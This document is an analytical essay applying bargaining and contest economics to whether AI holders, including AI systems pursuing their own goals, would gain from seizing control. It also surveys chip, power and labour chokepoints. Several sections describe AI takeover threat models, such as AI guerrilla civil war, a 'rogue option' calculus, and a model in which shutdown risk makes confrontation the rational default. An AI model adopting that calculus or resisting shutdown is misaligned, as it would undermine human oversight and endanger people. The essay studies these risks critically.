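# Economic incentives for holders of advanced AI to seize control by force

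## The question and the basic model of bargaining and fighting

Advanced AI systems may come to produce a large share of an economy's output, and they may also give whoever commands them new means of coercion. Such a party can trade with everyone else or try to take control by force. Which option would benefit it more is an economic question, one that economists and political scientists have long asked about bandits, autocrats and rival states.

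AI production depends on chips, electric power, skilled work, and political consent, which others control and which are hard to replicate. People disagree about how strong this dependence is. The gains from AI may go mostly to a few people or spread widely. The question is whether needing other people makes the commander of an advanced AI more peaceful or more predatory, and whether the answer depends on who gets the gains.

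There are decent arguments on both sides. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that where AI complements human work, people "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes him as an example of the hopeful view. But a strong buyer might prefer to own outright anything a supplier can withhold, and high prices make the supplier worth robbing, if robbery works. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people might keep well-paid work even if AI does every task better. Yet Mohseni reports that even he allows an exception, which is that if a producer can turn energy into computing, starving people and building more AI could be profitable.

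### Parties and forms of seizure

A *holder* is whoever commands an advanced AI system. This can be a company, a government, a faction within either, or the system itself if it acts on its own goals. *Seizure* means taking control of a state, a territory or productive assets by force or the threat of it, outside agreed rules. Takeover bids and taxes that a legislature passed in the ordinary way are not seizure.

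Seizure can take several forms. Officials or officers who command AI systems might turn them on their own state in a coup. A government might go to war for another country's chip plants or data centres, or send troops into an AI company at home and expropriate the owners. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, raises the possibility that races between countries lead governments to nationalise AI companies. Combined with AI surveillance and an automated security sector, nationalisation could give one or a few people unusually lasting power. Nationalisation under existing law, with compensation, would fall outside the definition of seizure, though the power it concentrates might tempt somebody to attempt one.

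AI systems themselves might also try to take over. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that they would not need a government to do so. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems inside an existing country could fight one, perhaps as loosely coordinated guerrillas, with weak states the most exposed. If they won, they might form an AI state, which could later fight other states. The attacker might be one very capable agent, a swarm of copies, or a corporation of quite different systems. Goldstein thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players, which is also the reason for using one model for coups, wars and takeovers. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the bargaining is the people who control it.

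### When seizure beats the present division

Let V be the total output the parties produce while at peace. The holder's *peaceful share*, s, is the fraction of V it gets if nobody fights. If the holder tries to seize control, it wins with probability p and pays a fighting cost c whether it wins or loses.

A winner rarely inherits the whole of V. Fighting destroys things, the losers sabotage what they can, and people whose cooperation mattered stop cooperating. *Retained output*, r, is the fraction of output that survives a seizure after all of that. On average, then, seizure beats the present division if

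p·r·V − c > s·V

If V = 100, p = 0.8, c = 5 and s = 0.5, the holder gets 50 at peace and has an 80% chance of winning a fight. When r = 0.3, seizure yields an expected 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 19, which is less than 50. When r = 0.9, it yields 67. The holder is equally strong in both cases, and the prize looks equally large from outside. With these numbers, seizure yields more than peace only if r is above 0.6875.

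At r = 0.3, more strength does little for the holder, because even certain victory would get it only 25, half of what it already has. Dependence on other people lowers r. A holder has a low r if its production stops when engineers walk out or a foreign supplier stops selling to it, and a higher r if it can force the engineers to work. Coercion can therefore raise r above a different quantity in Mohseni's model, the AI's *independence* (θ), which is the fraction of output it could manage with no cooperation at all.

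The holder's peaceful share matters as much as r. At r = 0.9, the holder would not attack if its share were above 0.67, and at r = 0.3, it would attack if its share were below 0.19. A holder that depends heavily on others may therefore still use force if it gets almost nothing from the peaceful arrangement.

The inequality is crude in at least one respect, because in it a failed attacker loses only its share and its fighting cost. Real plotters can also lose their liberty or their lives. Suppose the holder regards failure as a loss of 100 on top of the fighting cost. At r = 0.9 the attempt is then worth 72 − 20 − 5 = 47, which is again less than the 50 the holder gets at peace.

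### Why a new bargain is cheaper than a fight

With r = 0.9 and no extra aversion to failure, the holder gains 17 by attacking. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that such a gain does not explain an attack, because the calculation leaves out what the other side would concede to avoid the fight.

Suppose the other side also loses 5 units by fighting, and 90 units survive whoever wins. Its expected return from fighting is 0.2 × 90 − 5 = 13, so it would rather hand over anything up to 87 than fight. The holder prefers anything above 67 to fighting. Both sides therefore prefer a split of 75 to 25 over fighting. The model predicts a new division in which the holder's share rises because of what it could do by force.

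Fearon gives a simpler example. Two people can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth an expected $30 to each, so any split that gives one person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon treats war as a costly lottery, so someone always loses something that a deal could have saved.

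The *bargaining range* is the set of divisions that both parties prefer to fighting. Suppose V = 100, p = 0.6 and r = 1, so that nothing is lost in the takeover itself, and fighting costs are 15 for the holder and 20 for the other side. The holder's return from fighting is 60 − 15 = 45, so it accepts any share above 45. The other side's return is 40 − 20 = 20, so it concedes up to 80. The bargaining range therefore gives the holder between 45 and 80. Each party's *disagreement point* is what it is left with if bargaining fails, here 45 for the holder and 20 for the other side.

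The range runs from 45 to 80, and its width of 35 is the sum of the two costs. The parties could settle anywhere inside it. John Nash's standard solution picks the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which here gives the holder 62.5. A more patient or more stubborn bargainer would get more.

Cheaper fighting narrows the range. With the odds held at 0.6 and nothing lost in the takeover:

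| Holder's cost | Other side's cost | Holder accepts above | Other side concedes up to | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 45 | 80 | 35 |
| 6 | 8 | 54 | 68 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 58.5 | 62 | 3.5 |

So AI weapons that made the losses from war small would not by themselves make war rational. They would narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, and an offer that misses by a few units would now fall outside it. But some range remains as long as both sides lose something by fighting.

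The bargaining range can, however, be very bad for everyone but the holder. If the holder has a 99 per cent chance of victory at a cost of 1, it accepts nothing below 98 out of 100. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human power for this sort of reason, writing that strategic models do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills. But if only half of output would survive the seizure, the same holder gets 0.99 × 50 − 1 = 48.5 from fighting and gains from any deal above that. People who could not win a fight may still have considerable bargaining power, provided the holder would lose their output by fighting them.

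Mohseni also points out that a bargain guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which can be well below what it would have had if the two had never met. Suppose the other side could have produced 40 alone, and fighting would leave it with 20. An agreement that gives it 25 is peaceful and wastes nothing, but the other side is still 15 worse off than if the holder had never existed. In his model, unless the AI cares about people, they avoid this outcome only if the AI depends on what they supply or they can impose costs on it that are large relative to its output.

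A concession made under threat can itself count as a seizure of control by force, if it hands over a ministry or a power grid outside agreed rules. Even a confident forecast that nobody will fight therefore doesn't rule out a seizure, because the government may give in to the threat.

### What the result assumes

Fearon's argument depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, the parties do not enjoy gambling. A leader who prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half might fight even when a deal was available. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and can think of few examples, though Hitler may be one. Third, the prize can be divided.

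Of the three assumptions, divisibility is the least likely to hold for AI. The Franco-Prussian war began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and no one proposed sharing it by having the candidates alternate. Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature, because states can usually add money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Income from AI can be divided as easily as any other income, but control of a single powerful system may be harder to divide.

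*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations that cannot agree on what policy a jointly owned AI should follow. Each may then prefer to build its own, which leads to an arms race. To avoid this, the paper proposes starting to design systems suited to joint ownership. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, likewise suggests that technical means of sharing control could prevent wars over how powerful systems should be used. In Fearon's terms, both proposals would make an indivisible good, like a throne, easier to divide, like land. Neither addresses the risk that one party agrees to share control and later locks the other out.

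Fearon gives two main explanations for why wars happen even though there is nearly always a better deal. First, each side hides its true strength and has reason to exaggerate it. Second, a deal fails because one party will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now, which is a *commitment problem*. He finds a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, less convincing. He sets aside the case of leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear the losses, though he calls it very important in practice. Goldstein adds a shortage of focal points, the shared landmarks, such as borders and cities, that help enemies agree on limits. AI systems may lack some of these, since they may have no cities that an enemy could agree to spare.

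An analyst can use these reasons to judge when fighting becomes more likely, but not to identify which disputes will lead to it. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war occurred is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. This is a fair warning against using an inequality in the model to predict when a coup will happen.

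### When the AI system is the holder

Output is a reasonable stand-in for what a company or a government wants, but an AI system acting on its own goals might want something else, or might want little. In an essay for his series on solving the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith makes a version of the comparison that allows for this. He compares the AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best way of gaining power that people did not intend it to have, with its best non-rogue option. He describes the rogue option by its chance of success, what the AI gains if it succeeds, the path it must follow to get there, and what happens if it fails.

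Whether going rogue is rational then depends on how the AI values each piece. Ambition is how much it wants what it would gain by succeeding, inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, and failure-aversion is how bad it finds getting caught. The AI weighs all of this against its satisfaction with the best peaceful alternative. One of his illustrations is an employee who considers stealing from her firm by hacking the payment system. The money would be useful to her, as it would to nearly anyone, but that is very little evidence that she will steal it, since she may like her job, think theft is wrong, or expect to be caught.

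An AI can see some value in power and still have a better option than seizing it. Carlsmith makes this point to correct a habit in writing about AI risk, including his own earlier work, of concluding that a capable AI would seize power because power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose an AI's present arrangement gives it 95 per cent of everything it could ever want. A takeover that has an 80 per cent chance of success and yields nothing if it fails is worth at most 80 per cent to that AI, however large V is.

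Carlsmith grants that the usual argument works in one case, when the AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it is so far ahead that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Then p is close to 1 and c is close to 0, so the inequality reduces to r > s. An AI with inhibitions can also look for a route that does not trigger them. He finds it disturbingly plausible that a very fast rise in capabilities would produce such an AI, but far from obvious, because other capable systems would already exist and some of them would be guarding it. Even with this advantage, r still matters, because an AI that needs people would compare what it could keep after a takeover with what it already gets.

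People disagree strongly about how much an AI would value the peaceful alternative. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier version of the essay, guesses that its value would be very close to zero, because the commenter expects almost no overlap between the AI's values and ours and doubts that people could commit in advance to sharing with it. If that is right, low retained output does not protect people, since the seizure that yielded 19 in the first example is worse for the AI than a peaceful 50 but better than almost nothing. Mohseni cites Barnett (2024) for an opposite view, that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

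Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares what an AI gains from cooperating with people and from taking over. In his model, the AI earns a steady reward each period, values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the previous one's, and faces a 1 per cent chance per period that people shut it down for good. Cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward to the AI. A takeover is worth 99, minus a one-off loss, so the AI does better by taking over unless that loss exceeds roughly 49. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront people by default, unless alignment or institutions prevent it.

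The result is sensitive to the chance that the AI is shut down if it cooperates. If that chance is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, his formula makes cooperation worth about 91, and takeover is better only if its cost is below 8. With no risk of shutdown, takeover is worse than cooperation even at zero cost, because the AI gives up one period's reward while carrying it out.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI, needing nobody's help, goes on earning its full reward afterwards, which sets both p and r to 1. If the AI kept only half its reward, a free takeover would be worth 49.5, slightly less than cooperating at the original 1 per cent risk. His conclusion that confrontation is the default therefore depends on an assumption about production that he never argues for in setting up the model.

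### A late start for economists

Thompson (2026) notes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that economists "have written little about existential risk from AI". Most of the papers he lists assume that a misaligned AI would do harm and examine how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster growth. A rare exception is a 2018 paper by Joshua Gans, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might refrain from seizing every resource because it could not be sure of controlling the other AIs it would use to seize them.

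Formal models of AI and conflict date mostly from 2024 to 2026, and they do not all measure the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. This definition includes a failed trade negotiation but excludes an extortionate bargain that wastes nothing. Goldstein compares war with peace. Mohseni compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI, which is a harder standard for the bargain to meet.

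Thompson considers an AI that can either buy zinc or steal it. The AI gains more from theft than from trade unless people can punish theft, and Thompson then asks what else might restrain an AI too strong to punish. He takes his reasoning from decades-old work on how autocrats tax their subjects and how bandits in precolonial Africa came to trade with people they could have robbed.

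## Producing or taking: what contest models say about needed inputs

The comparison between seizure and peace treated the holder's chance of winning and its cost of fighting as fixed, but the holder partly chooses both. Putting more of its resources into weapons and guards leaves less for production. Economists study this choice with contest models, in which each party divides its resources between producing output and fighting over it.

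In *The analytics of continuing conflict* (1988), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described production and appropriation as two normal ways of earning an income. A self-interested person, group or nation divides its effort between them until a little more effort would bring the same return in either. Appropriation includes defence, so "arms" in these models means any resources a party uses to take output or to stop others from taking it. The holder of an AI system might have to divide computing power, which can run factories or steer weapons. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* points out that even a decision to plant a crop or build a factory depends on whether the owner can protect it.

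### How arms turn into income

A *contest function* is a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The most common one is

p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

where F1 and F2 are the two sides' arms and m is the *decisiveness* of the contest. If one side has twice the arms of the other, it wins 59 per cent of the time at m = 0.5, 67 per cent at m = 1, 80 per cent at m = 2 and 97 per cent at m = 5. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe m as a measure of noise: the higher it is, the less luck matters. One can read p1 as the chance of taking everything or as the fraction each side gets in a division, as Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes. For parties who do not mind risk, the two usually come to the same thing.

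With this formula nobody stays unarmed, because a single rifle would win everything against an unarmed opponent. That prediction depends on the formula. Hirshleifer also proposed a version based on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio, in which an unarmed side still has a fair chance against a lightly armed one. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, finds that the difference version can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war. Evidence does little to settle which formula is right. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions for armed conflict, and a value of m for conflicts fought with advanced AI would be a guess.

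AI researchers have made some use of contest functions, mostly to study races between developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) applies the ratio formula with m = 1 to developers who would all be harmed by a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. By the paper's formula, if the winner takes everything, an evenly matched state will join a rival's pause if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold falls to about 0.8 when the outcome depends more on chance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize. In an illustrative calibration, the labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to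 AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

In these three models, nobody chooses between production and arms, and nobody takes anything by force. The models that cover these behaviors are older and do not involve AI.

### Two sides that need each other

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, asked whether the strong grow stronger when each side can either produce or fight. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, an implementation in code under the same title, sets out the equations. Each side has resources R and splits them between productive effort E and arms F, so R = E + F. Joint income is

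I = (E1^(1/k) + E2^(1/k))^k

The number k measures how complementary the two sides' inputs are. At k = 1, the inputs are simply added together, so neither side gains from the other's presence. At k = 2, two sides that each put in 50 produce 200 together, while one side putting in 100 alone produces only 100. Heley gives closer trade between nations as an example of a rising k.

All income goes into a common pool, which the contest function divides between the two sides. Each side chooses the level of arms that maximizes its share, p·I, taking the other side's choice as given.

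Suppose side 1 moves one small unit from production to arms. Its share of the pool rises by the proportion m·(1 − p1)/F1. The pool shrinks by the proportion E1^(1/k − 1) / (E1^(1/k) + E2^(1/k)). Side 1 stops arming where the two are equal. If the sides are identical, p1 is one half, so the gain is m/2F. The loss is 1/2E, whatever the value of k. Setting them equal gives

F = m·E

At m = 1 both sides therefore put half of everything they have into arms, and at m = 0.5 a third.

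In this model, complementarity does not affect how much equals put into arms. When the sides need each other more, a unit of production is worth more, which is a reason to produce. But the pool is also worth more, which is a reason to arm, and between equals the two effects cancel exactly.

An edge in weapons changes who gets the income but not how much the two sides waste on arms. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) includes a weight in the contest function for better military technology or favourable geography. Suppose AI gives its holder an 80 per cent chance of winning when both sides have equal arms, each side has 150 units of resources, and m and k are both 1. In the model's solution, the holder puts 50 units into arms and the other side puts in 100, and the holder takes 100 of the 150 units produced. Without the edge, each side would put 75 units into arms and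 take 75, so total arming is 150 in both cases.

### The paradox of power

Now suppose the stronger side has 200 units and the weaker side has 100, with m = 1 and no edge for either. The results below come from solving the two sides' conditions together, not from Hirshleifer's article.

| Complementarity (k) | Stronger side's arms | Weaker side's arms | Stronger side's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
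| 1 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 61 | 57% |
| Rising without limit | 87 | 55 | 61% |

At k = 1, the weaker side arms itself as heavily as the stronger one despite having half the resources, and the two sides split the income equally. Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*. Poorer contenders have reason to fight harder because they gain more from a larger share of the joint income than from the little they could add to it.

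Complementarity weakens the paradox. At k = 2, the weaker side cuts its arms from 75 to 61 and gets 43 per cent of the income instead of half. Its productive effort is now the scarcer input. One more unit of it adds about 2.7 to joint income, compared with 1.6 for a unit from the stronger side, so the weaker side gives up more output for each weapon. A supplier of a scarce complementary input may therefore fight less, and get a smaller share of the income, because its effort is worth more in production.

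Even in the table's last row, the weaker side does better than its third of the resources would suggest. It would do better still if neither side could take anything. With no arms and k = 2, joint income would be 583, and a competitive market would pay the weaker side 241, compared with the 127 it gets in the contest.

Hirshleifer found that the paradox reverses, with the richer side gaining on the poorer one, only when the contest is decisive enough. With k = 1 and decisiveness m = 5, the weaker side spends all of its 100 units on arms and the stronger side spends 119 of its 200. The stronger side then takes 71 per cent of what they produce, more than its two-thirds share of the resources, but together they produce 81 units instead of a possible 300. AI weapons that turned a small lead into near-certain victory would correspond to a high m.

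If the gap in resources is large enough, the weaker side also can't keep up. If the stronger side had 1,000 units to the other's 100, with m and k back at 1, the weaker side would spend everything on arms and get 30 per cent of the income. That is still a large share for the weaker side, and probably too large, because the model assumes that both sides can buy weapons at the same price and that everything the stronger side produces can be captured.

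### When being productive is a weakness

In Hirshleifer's model the two sides differ only in how much they have. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that when their resources are worth different amounts in production, the side whose resources are worth more at the margin has less power, other things equal.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give formulas for a simple case in which inputs just add up. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources and m = 1. Side 1 can turn a unit of resources into 4 units of output and side 2 can turn it into only 1, but both can turn it into the same amount of arms. By the formulas, side 1 puts 42 units of resources into arms and side 2 puts in 83. Side 1 then produces 233 of the 250 units of output but keeps only 83, a third of the total, while side 2 produces 17 and ends up with 167.

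Standard economics would predict the reverse, since competitive markets pay people more when they produce more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think the pattern fits much of history, when kings, lords and knights controlled violence and so lived better than the people who grew their food.

The result depends on side 1's talent being useless for fighting. If its resources were also four times as good at making weapons, it would take 55 per cent of the income instead of 33. An AI holder whose system improves both factories and weapons therefore does not suffer from its own productivity. A supplier whose skill is valuable in production but useless in a fight, such as an engineer who keeps a plant running, is more likely to suffer.

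Skaperdas also found that parties can avoid conflict even if they deal with each other only once. But one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate, so a productive party can live in peace and still get very little.

### What the model leaves out

In Hirshleifer's model the weaker side can't threaten to stop working unless it gets half the income, because both sides choose their efforts at the same moment and the contest function then divides what they have made. Such a threat could be powerful. In the k = 2 case, if the weaker side withdrew its productive effort and the stronger side's effort stayed the same, joint income would fall from 295 to 119. The model also understates how badly one party may need another, because a side that works alone still produces something at any value of k. It therefore contains no true chokepoint, meaning an input available only from one supplier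 or from suppliers who act together.

Neither side can leave the contest, either. The stronger side gets 168 in the k = 2 contest, though it could make 200 by itself if nobody attacked it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that parties may give up trade altogether when protecting it costs too much.

Fighting destroys nothing in the basic model either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add destruction, which makes settling better than fighting for both sides but doesn't necessarily lead them to arm less. Take the k = 1 example, in which each side spends 75 on arms and the two together produce 150. If war would destroy 40 per cent of that output, each side expects 45 from fighting and 75 from dividing the output according to their odds of winning. They settle, but each still spends 75 on arms, because arms determine the division. If they instead agreed to split equally what they save by avoiding war, each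 would spend 56 on arms and get 94. The rule for dividing output therefore affects how much they waste on arms, even when they never fight.

In Hirshleifer's model, the same arms serve for both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and look for conditions under which nobody buys offensive weapons and property is fully secure, so the owner of a valuable input need not fear attack. This outcome is impossible under the ratio formula with a single kind of arms, because someone always has a reason to arm.

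The sides also meet only once, so no one can later refuse to deal with a party that grabs a large share. However, Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that repeated meetings can encourage fighting, because a party that cares a lot about the future may fight now to weaken its rival for good.

Hirshleifer's model leaves out conquest, the omission that matters most for seizure. A side that does badly in the contest loses part of one period's income but keeps its land, its people and its ability to arm again. A coup or an invasion can take those too. The weaker side's good results in the table depend on the assumption that it can't be eliminated.

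### Inputs that can be withheld and inputs that can be captured

An owner can withhold an input if they can stop supplying it and force would not bring it back. An input can be captured if whoever wins control gets it in working order. The contest model does not distinguish between these cases because everything in it ends up in the common pool.

In another model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, two sides contest a territory, but each keeps its own human capital, meaning its people's skills. Suppose there are 100 units of land, each side has 100 units of skilled labour, and output is the square root of land times labour. If they divide the land equally, each side produces √(50 × 100) ≈ 71, for a total of about 141. If they fight and the loser's people flee, the winner has all the land but only its own workers, so it produces √(100 × 100) = 100. Retained output is then 0.71 of the peacetime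 total, even though the fighting destroyed nothing. If each side has an even chance of winning, fighting gives it an expected output of 50, compared with 71 from dividing the land.

Suppose instead that the winner can force the loser's people to work as well as before. It then has 100 units of land and 200 of labour and produces 141, so retained output is 1. At even odds a fight is worth 71, the same as peace. Being able to capture workers makes a larger difference to a holder with an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the workers can flee, fighting is worth 80 to it, less than the 89 it would get from a settlement that gives it 80 per cent of the land. If it can capture them, fighting is worth 113, more than any settlement that gives it only land.

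Many inputs can be seized only in part. A winner may capture a factory intact but lose the staff who know how to run it. Thompson argues that people can withhold future output even from an AI too strong to punish, because it cannot steal what they have not yet produced. The more complementary an input is, the more it strengthens an owner who can withhold it and endangers one who cannot.

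## Which inputs AI production still needs from other people

In late 2026, AI production depends on other people at nearly every step, from building the machines that print chips to deciding what research to do. The power this gives them depends on whether they can withhold an input, whether the holder could capture it, and how long the holder would take to replace it.

Who counts as an outsider depends on the holder. A government can usually compel the power companies and builders on its own territory, but the United States does not command the Dutch and Taiwanese companies in its chip supply chain. An AI company employs its researchers and may own its data centres, but buys most of its other inputs. An AI system acting on its own goals owns nothing, at least at first.

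Some refusals also do harm much sooner than others. A power cut stops a data centre immediately, but a ban on new chips leaves the installed ones running. Suppose a holder's stock of chips would have doubled every year in peacetime. Without new chips, it would have half the stock it would otherwise have had after one year and an eighth after three, even if none broke. A holder that expects to win a fight in a few months might therefore ignore an embargo that would cripple it in a few years.

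### Lithography machines

Advanced AI chips depend on lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the commercial EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML plans to build about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. ASML's third-quarter sales imply a price of roughly €240 million per machine. Output could reach about 110 machines in 2028, but ASML expects even that to fall short of demand.

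Export controls led by the United States already bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, which has the money, the engineers and a strong motive to build its own. China's progress is therefore the best available evidence of how long it takes to replace these machines.

China so far has prototype EUV machines. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* relays a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers completed one in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip. Beijing's target for working chips is 2028, people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic, and outside experts doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

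In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of about 15 watts, while commercial machines need around 500. The real gap may be wider, since Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to measure output at the source, before any light is lost on the way to the chip. The company also didn't switch the device on at the exhibition. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for a rival design, according to the Russian-language report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). The blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, puts ASML's development costs at more than €6 billion over 17 years. The light source is also only one part of a machine that draws on more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

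China has found a partial substitute for EUV machines in older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can produce fine patterns if they expose the same layer several times. Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has used this method to approach the density of 5-nanometre chips, still behind the best from Taiwan and South Korea. Chris Mack, a lithography expert, told the site that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper if a layer needs four or more. Extra exposures also add defects. The embargo has not stopped China from making advanced chips, but it has made them more expensive and probably scarcer.

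The substitute relies partly on ASML, which still sells older machines to China and expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from there. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use, so this reliance may lessen. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist quoted in The Tribune, is wary of such announcements because he has not heard of any earlier Chinese DUV machine being used in mass production.

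Withholding an input also gives the buyer a reason to replace it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that Chinese customers have little reason to develop alternatives while they can buy from ASML, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*. Fouquet has a commercial interest in selling to China, but his argument is consistent with a forecast from Bernstein Research, which expects Chinese toolmakers to supply 52 per cent of their home market in 2028, up from 28 per cent in 2026, as Soha reports.

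### Chip plants and memory

Outside China, three companies compete to make the most advanced processors: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC matters most for AI, and even Google, which designs its own AI chips, depends on TSMC to make them. Most of TSMC's leading plants are in Taiwan, which people cite both as a reason for China to invade and as a reason for it not to.

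According to figures compiled by the blogger dnhkng, a new leading-edge chip plant costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Those figures apply only if suppliers are willing to sell, and a holder that had broken with ASML or the makers of specialist chemicals would also have to replace what they supply. Some of these inputs are easier to replace than they look. Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon before 2022, and Russia's invasion disrupted that supply without halting chipmaking.

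AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running without delays. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In normal times, no single company can cut off a buyer's supply, because the buyer can turn to the other two.

In a shortage, however, a single memory maker can hurt a buyer by refusing to sell, at almost no cost to itself, because the other two have nothing to spare and it can sell its whole output to someone else. Memory was short in 2026, and memory makers will have this leverage until the new plants open. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales of memory-related equipment to rise by about 75 per cent this year, and that its large customers expect demand for their own chips to exceed supply through at least 2028.

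### Power, labour and know-how

Outsiders can cut off electricity faster than any other input, but it also has the most possible suppliers. Each data centre depends on its local grid, so a utility or regulator can refuse or end its connection. The owner can respond by building elsewhere or generating power on site, though a gas plant still needs gas deliveries and someone to repair the turbines.

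New supply is slow to build even under favourable assumptions. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models an economy that suddenly has AI able to do all human cognitive work and invests heavily in robots. In that model, electricity generation still takes about four years to double, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital.

In the early years of Binder's boom, factories might employ more people than before, because there would be too few robots to meet demand. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, also expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers. They guess that better instructions, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs could raise physical output about tenfold. Overall dependence on human labour might therefore grow before it shrinks.

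Individual workers could lose bargaining power. If an AI can tell an untrained person through an earpiece which valve to turn, almost anyone can replace a worker who refuses. A strike would then work only if very large numbers of workers joined it.

Specialist engineers are in a stronger position, because much of what they know isn't written down. dnhkng points out that Samsung has the same ASML machines as TSMC and a comparable research budget, yet by his figures about half of its 3-nanometre chips work, compared with over 90 per cent of TSMC's. Chipmakers guard such numbers, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even with willing teachers, training American engineers for TSMC's Arizona plant took 12 to 18 months in Taiwan.

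*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies have a strong profit motive to train AI systems on what these workers know, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. If she is right, each plant that lets an AI learn from its engineers makes AI production less dependent on them, and this happens in peacetime, through ordinary business decisions.

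### Research work

AI systems already do much of the routine work of AI research. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now code entirely through AI. Anthropic, the company he co-founded, reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced that figure itself, partly from ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

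AI can do a large share of the work and still depend on people, just as tractors do most of the heavy work on a farm but harvest nothing without an operator. Cotra uses this comparison in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to define three milestones for any industry. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce some output without people, *parity* when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

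She thinks AI research has probably not reached even adequacy. If AI agents replaced every human researcher today, she expects they would get stuck and progress would "grind to a halt within weeks". If she is right, independence in research is close to zero in Mohseni's model, despite the 26 per cent. This is her judgement, and nobody has tested it. She would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, and she expects it to do so within a couple of years.

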